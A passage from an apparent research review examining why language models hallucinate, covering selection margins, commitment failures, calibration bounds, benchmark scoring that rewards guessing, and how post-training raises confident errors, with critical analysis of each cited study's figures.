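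The method couldn't reliably detect wrong details. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.535 on held-out questions, statistically indistinguishable from chance. A classifier using the full embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers were longer and more cautious. The false answers were closer in meaning to the questions than the true ones were.

Marín calls errors of this kind "geometrically invisible by construction". This is plausible for angles between text embeddings. Canberra and Sydney are both Australian cities that appear in similar texts, so an embedding model will place their names close together. But the result doesn't extend to the hidden states of the model that answers the question, which may differ in ways that the finished text does not. The result is also a reason for caution about probes tested on TruthfulQA, since they too could learn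 the style of the answers.

### What "basin" means in each theory

Two other research groups each use "attractor" in a different sense. Akarlar uses it for a false answer that a run enters easily and rarely leaves. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) proposes that a model's layers draw all prompts about one concept, such as the Python programming language, into a single region.

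| Source | What the basin surrounds | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A learned fact | Questions about missing facts end up far from every centre |
| Cherukuri and Varshney | The average state for uninformative prompts | False answers depend little on the question |
| Akarlar | A false answer already under way | States from correct runs seldom repair it |
| *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* | A topic | True and false answers on one topic lie close together |

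These theories differ on the role of random sampling. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the prompt and the weights fix the hidden state before the first digit, and the model invents a code without any random draw. In Akarlar's experiment, the same prompt leads to both true and false answers, and random sampling determines which basin a run enters. Evidence for one kind of basin is therefore not evidence for the other.

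The first two theories could both be correct, because a state far from every learned fact might also be close to the average state for uninformative prompts. Researchers could test this by measuring both distances for the same questions. In Liang and colleagues' examples, one adapter gave the code 95991 for two different new identifiers, which hints at such a default.

Popular misconceptions fit neither theory well. Cherukuri and Varshney give each misconception its own basin, but their proof assumes that the hidden states already form such clusters. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors on TruthfulQA arose when the model failed to suppress misleading content, while errors on plain factual questions arose when it failed to coordinate the features that retrieve the answer. If that is right, a falsehood like Sydney and an invented code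 need different explanations, even if the model states both with the same confidence.

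## When the right answer is present but another word wins

Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, however small its lead. A model can therefore give the same wrong answer every time, even if the right one scores almost as high. Three papers from 2026 examine how often this happens and what stops the model from giving the right answer.

### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, describe the contest between tokens with a selection margin:

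M = z_a − z_b

Here z_a is the logit of the correct answer's first token, and z_b is the highest logit among the other tokens that contain a letter or digit. The correct token wins if M is positive.

Since a logit is the product of the final hidden state h with the token's row of W, one can also write it as

z_a = s_a‖w_a‖

where w_a is the row, ‖w_a‖ is its length, and s_a is how far h extends in the row's direction. Ruscio and Thompson call s_a the answer's support. Training fixes the length of the row, so only the support changes from one prompt to another.

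They then ask what would happen if the correct token had its usual amount of support. For each question that the model gets wrong, they set s_a to T, the median support for the correct token on questions that the model gets right:

h′ = h + (T − s_a)u_a

where u_a is a vector of length 1 in the direction of w_a. This edit also raises the logits of tokens with similar rows. Suppose that Canberra's row is (1, 0), Sydney's is (0.5, 1), and T is 7:

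| Hidden state | Canberra's logit | Sydney's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: (2, 3) | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Case 1 after the edit: (7, 3) | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Case 2: (2, 4) | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Case 2 after the edit: (7, 4) | 7 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

The edit makes Canberra win in case 1. In case 2, Sydney's logit also rises and stays ahead.

### Reading and restoring the right token

In the experiment, eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters each answered 500 factual questions under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, the right first token was not the top choice on 358 to 426 of the questions. A few of these failures were not really errors, because the researchers checked for the first token of only one accepted answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 24 of the 358 failures began with the first token of another accepted answer.

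To test whether the right token was already readable in the middle layers, the researchers used three readers:

- The logit lens applies the final normalisation and W directly to a middle layer's hidden state.
- A translator first predicts the final hidden state from the middle one, using a linear formula fitted on other questions.
- A probe learns to pick the right token out of a set of decoys.

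The decoys were the first tokens of answers to other questions of the same type, so a question about a capital city would have other capitals as decoys. The right token counted as readable if its best score in the middle layers beat every decoy's best score.

| Reader | Share of failures with a readable right token |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Translator | 33.3–42.5% |
| Probe | 27.2–30.8% |
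| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| All three readers agree | 9.8–16.0% |

Each question had up to eight decoys. With eight, random scores would favour the right token one time in nine, or 11 percent, which is close to the result for the probe trained on random labels. The real readers clearly found some information about the right answer, but this doesn't mean that the model had learned the answer. A model might rank Milan above eight other birthplaces only because a person's surname sounds Italian.

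The edit made the right first token the most likely one in 83 to 92 percent of the failures. Moving the hidden state the same distance in a random direction did so in less than 1 percent, and setting only the competitor's support to a typical level did so in 3 to 8 percent. Among five newer Qwen3 models, the edit worked for 47 percent of failures in the smallest and 85 percent in the largest.

These high rates are weak evidence of what the models had learned, because the researchers supplied the right answer by choosing which token to boost. The edit also worked on answers that no reader could find. Boosting a decoy by the same rule would probably make it win in many cases too, and would be a stricter control than a random direction. Ruscio and Thompson accept that the edit shows what is enough to change the model's choice, but not what originally caused the error.

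Readable answers were, if anything, harder to restore. The researchers paired failures in which the logit lens could read the right answer with failures in which it could not, choosing pairs with similar margins. In all eight models, the edit restored the readable answers less often, by 7 to 16 percentage points, although the difference could be due to chance in three of them. The researchers call this comparison provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up some records. They fixed that problem for the Qwen3 models and found the same pattern. So even when an answer is readable, the model may not have been about to give it.

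A general preference for common words may contribute to these errors, but it seems to explain few of them. Averaged over all questions, the final hidden state already favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67 to 82 percent of failures, and it tended to favour tokens that are frequent in ordinary text. But when the researchers removed the direction linked to frequency, the right token won in only 2 to 5 percent of cases.

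All these figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original code normalised the final hidden state twice, which distorted the logits. For one Qwen model, the token with the highest logit matched the model's actual top token only 16 percent of the time. The first version reported that the edit almost never worked in that model. In the corrected version, which also changed the prompts, the edit worked for 91 percent of the failures.

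### Why most full answers stay wrong

Ruscio and Thompson also applied the edit during generation, but only at the first token. The models produced the right first token in 82.7 to 92.5 percent of the failures, but the full right answer in only 30.5 to 38.0 percent.

The edit supplies only the first token, and the model generates the rest without help. If the right author is John Steinbeck, the model may continue "John" with "Grisham". When the full answer was right, the model may have learned it, or the first token may have been enough of a hint. For example, "Can" could be enough to produce "Canberra" because few capitals begin with those letters.

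Changing a prompt's format gives better evidence that a model has learned an answer, because nobody supplies any part of the answer. The researchers tried four formats, which differed in details such as "Question:" or "Q:". For each of the eight models, they found 18 to 45 questions that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They then copied the hidden state from the successful run into the failed one, about three quarters of the way through the layers. This restored the right first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 percent when the state came from a different question.

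The representation account predicts this result. The result is also cleaner evidence than Akarlar's patching experiment, because the two runs did not diverge through a random draw. However, the copied state came from a run that was about to produce the right token, so it may simply have carried the answer. The result also applies to only a small minority of the errors, since for most questions that a model got wrong, none of the four formats seems to have produced the right answer.

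### Probability divided among spellings

Greedy decoding compares individual tokens, but several tokens can begin the same answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral:

| First token | Probability | Begins an accepted answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | 0.244 | Yes |
| C | 0.131 | Yes |
| St | 0.115 | Yes |
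| Mos | 0.312 | No |

The probabilities of the three accepted beginnings add up to 0.490. (The paper gives 0.501, perhaps because it includes rarer spellings.) Greedy decoding still picks "Mos", because no other token is as probable. At a temperature of 1, the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the selection margin for "Saint" is ln(0.244/0.312), or about −0.25.

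Lowering the temperature makes this kind of error more likely. At T = 1, the software is 1.57 times as likely to draw one of the three accepted beginnings as to draw "Mos". At T = 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.92, and greedy decoding always picks "Mos".

To see how common such cases are, Yeom and colleagues gave each model 3,000 trivia and search questions, used greedy decoding, and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. For each wrong answer, they added up the probabilities of all possible first tokens of accepted answers. If the total was at least 0.2, they called the error a commitment failure. The table shows six of their nine instruction-tuned models.

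| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | First token wrong | First token matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 | 539 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 | 479 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

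Larger models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors were commitment failures. The researchers conclude that larger models more often give a wrong answer even though the right one is present in the model.

The last column weakens this conclusion. In about 80 percent of the commitment failures, the model chose a token that could begin the right answer and then continued with something else. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", all the probability on "Adam" counts towards the right answer, even if "Smith" was never likely to come next. If "The Beatles" is an accepted answer, even "The" counts. Without these cases, commitment failures make up only 3 to 10 percent of the wrong answers.

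Some of the answers with a matching first token may even have been right. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77 and 83 percent of those with a matching first token also matched an accepted answer at the second. A shortened true answer would fit this pattern, such as "Saint Basil's" when the list of accepted answers contains only "Saint Basil's Cathedral". One of the paper's own examples, "George Washington Carver" in place of "George Washington", fits less well, because the researchers marked a response as right if it contained an accepted answer.

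The paper's results for full-sentence answers conflict, so they don't settle how much knowledge the models contained. The main text reports that, for wrong answers, the total on the right answer's first tokens averaged 0.77 at the point where the answer appeared. An appendix describes that total as close to zero throughout.

Splitting the right answer's probability among several spellings also causes few of the errors in large chat models. When the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B got the first token wrong, one spelling typically held 99.9 percent of the right answer's probability, and the wrong token was typically 1.65 times as probable as all the right answer's possible first tokens combined. The researchers tested a decoding rule that groups tokens by meaning and picks the most probable group. It corrected 1.8 percent of these errors in that model and 2.4 percent in the large Llama chat model,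 or about two and four answers respectively. In the base versions, which had no post-training, it corrected 6.7 and 5.7 percent.

When the first token is wrong, a probability of 0.2 or more on the right answer doesn't show that the model had the knowledge to avoid the error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, each time giving one candidate a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Greedy decoding will get 60 questions right. In the other 40, the right answer had a probability of 0.4, so all 40 errors count as commitment failures, even though the model only weakly favored one candidate over the other.

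### Facts that a model has stored but does not recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, look for knowledge behind wrong answers without using probabilities or hidden states, which lets them test commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. In two tasks, the model sees the article's text up to the missing name and must complete the sentence or answer a question about it. In four others, it gets a question without the article. Two of these ask for the bassist and two for the band.

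The model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1 and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. The researchers say it has encoded, or stored, a fact if it passes either of the two tasks with the article's text, and that it knows the fact if it passes all four of the other tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the leading models at the time of testing, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without reasoning first, and still failed on 11 to 12 percent with reasoning.

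Part of this gap comes from the pass marks. Suppose a model has a 92 percent chance of passing each question, with or without the article, and the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two questions 99 percent of the time but all four only 72 percent of the time. The model would then seem to have stored many facts that it can't recall, even though the article made no difference. The article may also contain clues that help a model guess.

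The pass marks probably don't explain everything. GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's own direction, such as those asking for the bassist, for only 83 percent of its stored facts. Reasoning also helped models trained to use it recover 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but less than 20 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. This supports the distinction between missing and inaccessible facts, although reasoning would also help most with facts that a model had nearly recalled without it.

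Calderon and colleagues checked whether reasoning helped merely by making the answers more varied, so that a right one turned up more often. They counted how many of the eight answers to each question were right. In models trained to reason, more questions got right answers consistently, which greater variety alone would not produce. In most of the Gemma 3 models, which the researchers prompted to reason step by step, more questions got at least one right answer but fewer got right answers consistently, as one would expect from more varied guesses.

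### What random sampling can recover

These errors partly fit both accounts, because greedy decoding repeats them every time, but the model may still spread probability across several tokens. The sign of the selection margin determines whether greedy decoding gets the first token right, and its size determines how often random sampling does. The table assumes only two candidates and a temperature of 1.

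| Margin | Right in one sample | Right at least once in ten | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 43.8% | 99.7% | 0.69 nats |
| −2 | 11.9% | 71.9% | 0.37 nats |
| −5 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 0.04 nats |
| −9 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.001 nats |

Greedy decoding would give the wrong answer in all four rows, but only the last two would count as confident errors under Liang and colleagues' threshold of 0.1 nats.

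The commitment failures with a wrong first token can't be confident errors in this sense. If the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, the wrong token has at most 0.8, so the entropy is at least 0.50 nats. Ten samples will include an accepted first token at least 89 percent of the time. Semantic entropy should therefore flag many of these errors, even though the paper uses them to help explain confident hallucination.

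Repeated sampling reveals the disagreement more easily than it corrects the answer. If a wrong answer has the highest total probability, most samples will probably be wrong, and so will a majority vote. Grouping the sampled answers by meaning and choosing the most common one would help in cases like Saint Basil's Cathedral, where the right answer is the most probable once the probabilities of its different spellings are added up, but such cases seem to be rare in large chat models.

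The facts GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall could belong anywhere in the table, because the researchers graded each sample as right or wrong, which doesn't show whether the wrong answers matched.

*Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model knows an answer perfectly, by the paper's own measure, but is very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling. Lowering the temperature or drawing a practical number of extra samples would not correct such an error. The representation account explains it better than the uncertainty account does, particularly if confident errors suppress the right token, as some evidence suggests.

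## How training turns uncertain guesses into confident answers

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, using example answers, human preferences and automatic rewards. Assistants give wrong answers a high probability far more often than base models, which make many mistakes but rarely assign them a high probability.

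### Why a calibrated model has to guess

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated base model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Birthdays are another example. Suppose the training data mention birthdays 1,000 times. The birthdays of 200 people appear once each, and those of another 80 people appear ten times each. By a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the share of one-off mentions, here 20 percent, is roughly the chance that the next mention in fresh text will be of a birthday not seen before. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays that it has never seen. It can't tell which date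 is right for any of these people, so nearly all of these statements will be false. In simplified form, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training data grow and as the number of possible falsehoods per fact rises.

The bound uses the one-off facts only to estimate how many facts are missing, so it would still apply if a model memorised all 200 one-off birthdays and got every one right.

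Calibration here applies to whole facts rather than individual tokens. A model is calibrated if the facts it generates with a given probability appear about that often in natural text. Older trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were well calibrated word by word but mostly produced gibberish.

The bound doesn't explain errors in arithmetic or on facts that appear many times. It also doesn't explain why models invent references, since most books and articles are mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may come from limited capacity. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that a "fact" in this framework is anything that the source of the training text can contain, so a popular misconception in that text would count as a fact. The theorem covers a wrong birth date for the surveyor, but not the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital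 if the model learned it from its training data.

### Generating answers and judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". They also linked it to an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. In this task, half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do it by accepting a statement whose probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The researchers proved that

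err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, err_IIV is the error rate on the judging task ("is it valid?"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how much probability the model and real text give to the statements the model accepts.

Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and a model has learned 80 of them. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 100 true birthday statements and 36,400 false ones. The table compares two ways the model could handle the 20 birthdays it hasn't learned.

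| | Guesses evenly among the dates | Never mentions those people |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the judging task | 10% | 10% |
| Miscalibration, δ | 0 | 20% |
| Lower bound on false statements | 19.7% | Below zero |
| Actual false statements | 19.9% | 0 |

In both cases, the model rejects the 20 true statements it never learned, which are a tenth of the statements it judges. The model that never mentions those 20 people makes no false statements, but it isn't calibrated, because it states the other 80 birthdays more often than real text does.

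Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. A base model learns how often writers admit ignorance about a question, but their knowledge has different gaps from the model's.

Errors can also come from false statements in the training data or from a model poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which fits the uncertainty account. When they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters, which makes counting hard, so these errors fit the representation account better.

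The theorem sets a minimum error rate for calibrated models, but it doesn't imply that the errors are confident. For example, a calibrated model that knows nothing about a person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 0.3 percent.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the other gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, and the researchers argue that the tests therefore help hallucinations persist through post-training.

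"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, then giving 1 point for each right answer and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong one. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70 percent chance is worth −0.2. The net score on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to a threshold of 50 percent.

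*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later *Nature* version of the paper, tests this idea on commercial models using the SimpleQA questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions, so it got only 16.0 percent right but also only 20.8 percent wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini looks better. Telling GPT-5-mini in the prompt that errors carried no penalty was enough to make it answer almost everything. It then got 21.8 percent right, and its error rate more than tripled to 76.7 percent.

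The researchers also tried a simple remedy on four of the leading models of early 2026. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows the results when no penalty was stated. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's accuracy and net scores.

| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
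|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' wrong answers, so most of their errors apparently changed between two attempts. It removed only a third of Claude's errors. Claude had declined about a third of the questions without the check, so it may have avoided many of its less stable guesses. These measures of stability are rough because a model may misjudge whether two answers agree.

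The models also remained overconfident when the prompt stated a penalty for errors. When the penalty was 3 points per error, all four had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Fewer than 75 percent of the answers they chose to give were right.

These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing. They don't show how many hallucinations the scores cause, because the researchers didn't train models under different scoring rules.

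### Is hallucination built into the architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation based on incentives. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must produce a next token and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. Its probabilities reflect patterns in text, so a low probability doesn't mean that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge. Where the training data are sparse, the model produces something plausible. Even "I don't know" is just a sequence of tokens that it has learned to produce in certain contexts. On this view, better tests can change how often the model produces that phrase without enabling it to determine when the phrase is appropriate.

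The likely reply is that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web post about the research, likewise says that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when uncertain. An admission of ignorance can be just another sequence of tokens, as long as the model produces it at the right times. To do so, the model needs only a signal that tends to accompany missing knowledge, and a lack of similar text in training can provide one.

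GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it has such a signal. Without special instructions, it correctly answered about 43 percent of the questions it attempted. When it was told to guess, the share of the benchmark's questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 points. If its results on the questions it already attempted stayed the same, it got only about 9 percent of the extra questions right. It had therefore been declining questions that it was much less likely to answer correctly.

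The objection is stronger for falsehoods that a model has learned well. If many texts named Sydney as Australia's capital, the model couldn't detect the error from a lack of similar text. Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend an external program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any claim it can't verify. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. This shows that an external check can work, but it doesn't rule out other methods, and such a program can verify only what its database covers.

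### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4 lost calibration during post-training. On a multiple-choice test, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning. This loss isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that never hallucinates can't be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, as the birthday example shows. It becomes harmful when the model gives its guesses more probability than their accuracy justifies.

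*The Alignment Paradox* measures this harm in five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and the assistant made from it. The models answered 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA under greedy decoding. The researchers called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show how many of the confident answers were wrong.

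| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant | Increase | Confident answers wrong, base | Confident answers wrong, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

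The assistants gave confident answers more often, including right ones, which explains part of the increase in confident errors. But the share of confident answers that were wrong also rose in every pair. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493, so faulty labels don't explain this rise.

The threshold is weaker than it sounds because it applies to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not to the probability of the whole answer. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.82, 1, 1 and 1, the geometric mean is 0.95, but the whole answer has a probability of only 82 percent. A calibrated model could get nearly a fifth of such answers wrong. The Qwen and Mistral-7B assistants are wrong more often than that, so they are clearly overconfident. For the other two assistants, the comparison with their base models is better evidence of overconfidence than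 the error rate alone.

The paper's tables are also inconsistent. In the breakdown by dataset, Mistral-7B makes 63 confident errors before post-training and 1,630 after, and its accuracy rises from about 36 to 48 percent. In the main results, its accuracy falls from 52 to 42 percent. All versions of the results show a large increase in confident errors, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

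### The chat format and the stages of training

Assistants normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers for the user's turn and the reply. To test whether this format makes assistants overconfident, the researchers also gave them questions without the markers. The table shows the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base model | Assistant, chat format | Assistant, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
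| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

When given bare questions, the assistants still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. The researchers conclude that changes to the weights cause most of the increase. Their figures support this only weakly, because switching to bare questions removed about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85 percent for Llama. The comparison is also inexact, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two worked examples that the bare prompt lacked.

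Researchers can compare the stages of post-training in Tülu 3, a series of models built from Llama-3.1-8B, because its developers released the model after each stage. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length doesn't explain the differences between stages. The logit margin is the difference between the two highest logits at the start of the answer.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers wrong | First-token entropy | First-token logit margin |
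|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.63 nats | 1.26 |
| Training on example answers | 258 | 8% | 2.82 nats | 1.47 |
| Preference training | 621 | 12% | 2.15 nats | 1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 852 | 13% | 1.94 nats | 2.02 |

Confident errors increased at every stage, so preference training can't be the only cause.

The researchers also converted the hidden states of Mistral-7B's middle layers into logits to see where in the network the confidence appears. For confident answers, the margin stayed near zero through most of the network and rose above 4 in the last few layers. This happened for both right and wrong answers, but both groups had to end with large margins because the researchers had selected them for high final confidence. The pattern shows where the model settles on an answer, but it doesn't explain why some of those answers are false.

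### Can sampling still detect these errors?

At a temperature of 0.7, the repeat rate for confident errors was 68.4 percent for Mistral, as reported earlier, and 72.3 percent for Qwen3-8B. At a temperature of 1, the rates fell to 44.1 percent for Mistral and 49.5 percent for Qwen3-8B. The correct answer appeared in only about 12 and 11 percent of cases, respectively, so the added randomness mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

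*The Alignment Paradox* reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for assistants, which is close to chance. The paper doesn't specify which questions these scores cover. An appendix gives scores of 0.535 and 0.516 for a detector based on agreement among ten samples, but only on answers that had already passed the 0.95 threshold. If the 0.51 comes from the same selection, it mainly shows that agreement can't separate right from wrong among answers chosen for high confidence.

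Other evidence suggests that sampling still works for many assistants on ordinary question sets. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.79 came from chat models, all of them post-trained. The two-answer check also removed many errors from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But Pawar and colleagues got scores of only 0.48 to 0.62 with GPT-5.4, so the method may be failing on some newer assistants.

Even among the confident answers, the entropy of the final layer's token distribution partly distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen. A wrong answer with a probability of 96 percent and a right one with 99.9 percent will both usually repeat when the model is sampled again, but their entropies differ.

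### Does preference training push confidence without limit?

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Its loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(βΔ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a constant, often 0.1. Δ measures how much further the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did before this training. The loss always falls as Δ grows. *The Alignment Paradox* argues that training therefore keeps widening the gap, even if the model has no knowledge to justify a preference, and that this drives the top token's probability towards 1.

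The pressure to widen the gap never reaches zero, but it weakens as the gap grows. With β at 0.1, it is about 75 times weaker at a Δ of 50 than at the start of training, when Δ is 0, so real training may stop long before the gap becomes extreme. A wide gap also doesn't require a confident answer. If both answers start at 30 percent probability, the model can raise Δ to 8 by cutting the rejected answer to 0.01 percent and leaving the preferred one unchanged. And if the preferred answer is "I don't know", the model learns from the same loss to admit ignorance. The outcome depends on which answers the training data favour. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about tests.

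The researchers' remedy limits how far the gap can reduce the loss. It replaces βΔ with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling:

ceiling = M₀ exp(−γH / ln|V|)

H is the original model's entropy at the first token, |V| here is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and M₀ and γ are constants. With M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 if the original model is certain and 1.4 if it spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, it no longer affects training.

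The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, which the researchers trained repeatedly on the same 3,000 pairs.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

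The largest reduction, 35.3 percent, came after eight passes, when ordinary DPO was also making the model less accurate. After one pass, the ceiling prevented only 39 errors. The assistant already made 1,615 confident errors before the experiment began. The ceiling stopped further training from adding to them, but after ten passes it had reduced that number by only about 8 percent. For Qwen3-8B, DPO didn't cause runaway growth in the margin, and the ceiling made little difference.

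### Does the right answer remain inside?

*The Alignment Paradox* reports that in confident errors the right answer's first token is "suppressed deep within the vocabulary". This seems to contradict Ruscio and Thompson, who used one of their methods to read the right token from the middle layers in 23 to 42 percent of failures. Yeom and colleagues also found that in many wrong answers, the model gave substantial probability to the first token of an accepted answer.

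The studies examined different errors. Ruscio and Thompson, like Yeom and colleagues, included wrong answers at every level of confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* selected wrong answers that had very high probability, which left little probability for any other answer.

The two studies also used different measures. *The Alignment Paradox* ranks the right token against the model's entire vocabulary, whereas Ruscio and Thompson compared it with at most eight decoys. A token ranked 42nd among Mistral-7B's 32,768 is in the top 0.2 percent and could rank above all eight decoys, although the decoys are plausible answers and may rank highly too. The same token could therefore count as suppressed in one study and readable in the other.

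When the assistants were confidently wrong, the rank of the right token depended heavily on how well known the fact was, as the table shows. Many PopQA questions are about obscure subjects, while TriviaQA's subjects are generally better known.

| Model and dataset | Median rank | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16 | 28% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 46% |
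| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 56% |

When asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, Qwen3-8B answered Saskatoon, the province's largest city, with a probability of 98.7 percent. The correct answer, Regina, ranked second in a middle layer but 14th in the layer just before the last. When the correct answer ranks highly in a middle layer like this, the model has probably stored some information about it. If the correct answer to an obscure question never ranks highly in any layer, the model may never have learned it.

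Post-training doesn't seem to cause the right token's low rank. The right token ranked first in 3.8 percent of the assistant's confident errors and 4.1 percent of the base model's, presumably because the right and wrong answers sometimes begin with the same token. The comparison is rough because the base model made only 97 such errors.

The paper also cites its probes as evidence that the hidden states don't retain the right answer, but the probes only predicted whether an answer was right or wrong, with an AUROC of up to 0.82. A hidden state could signal that a subject is unfamiliar without containing the missing fact. Some of the probes' success may come from recognising the dataset, since PopQA supplied about 72 percent of Mistral's confident errors but only half of its confident correct answers.

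About three in ten of Mistral-7B's confident errors remained even when the researchers gave it a passage or database entry containing the answer. This suggests that a wrong association can be strong enough to override the prompt. The representation account explains this better than a simple lack of knowledge does.

### Base models and assistants

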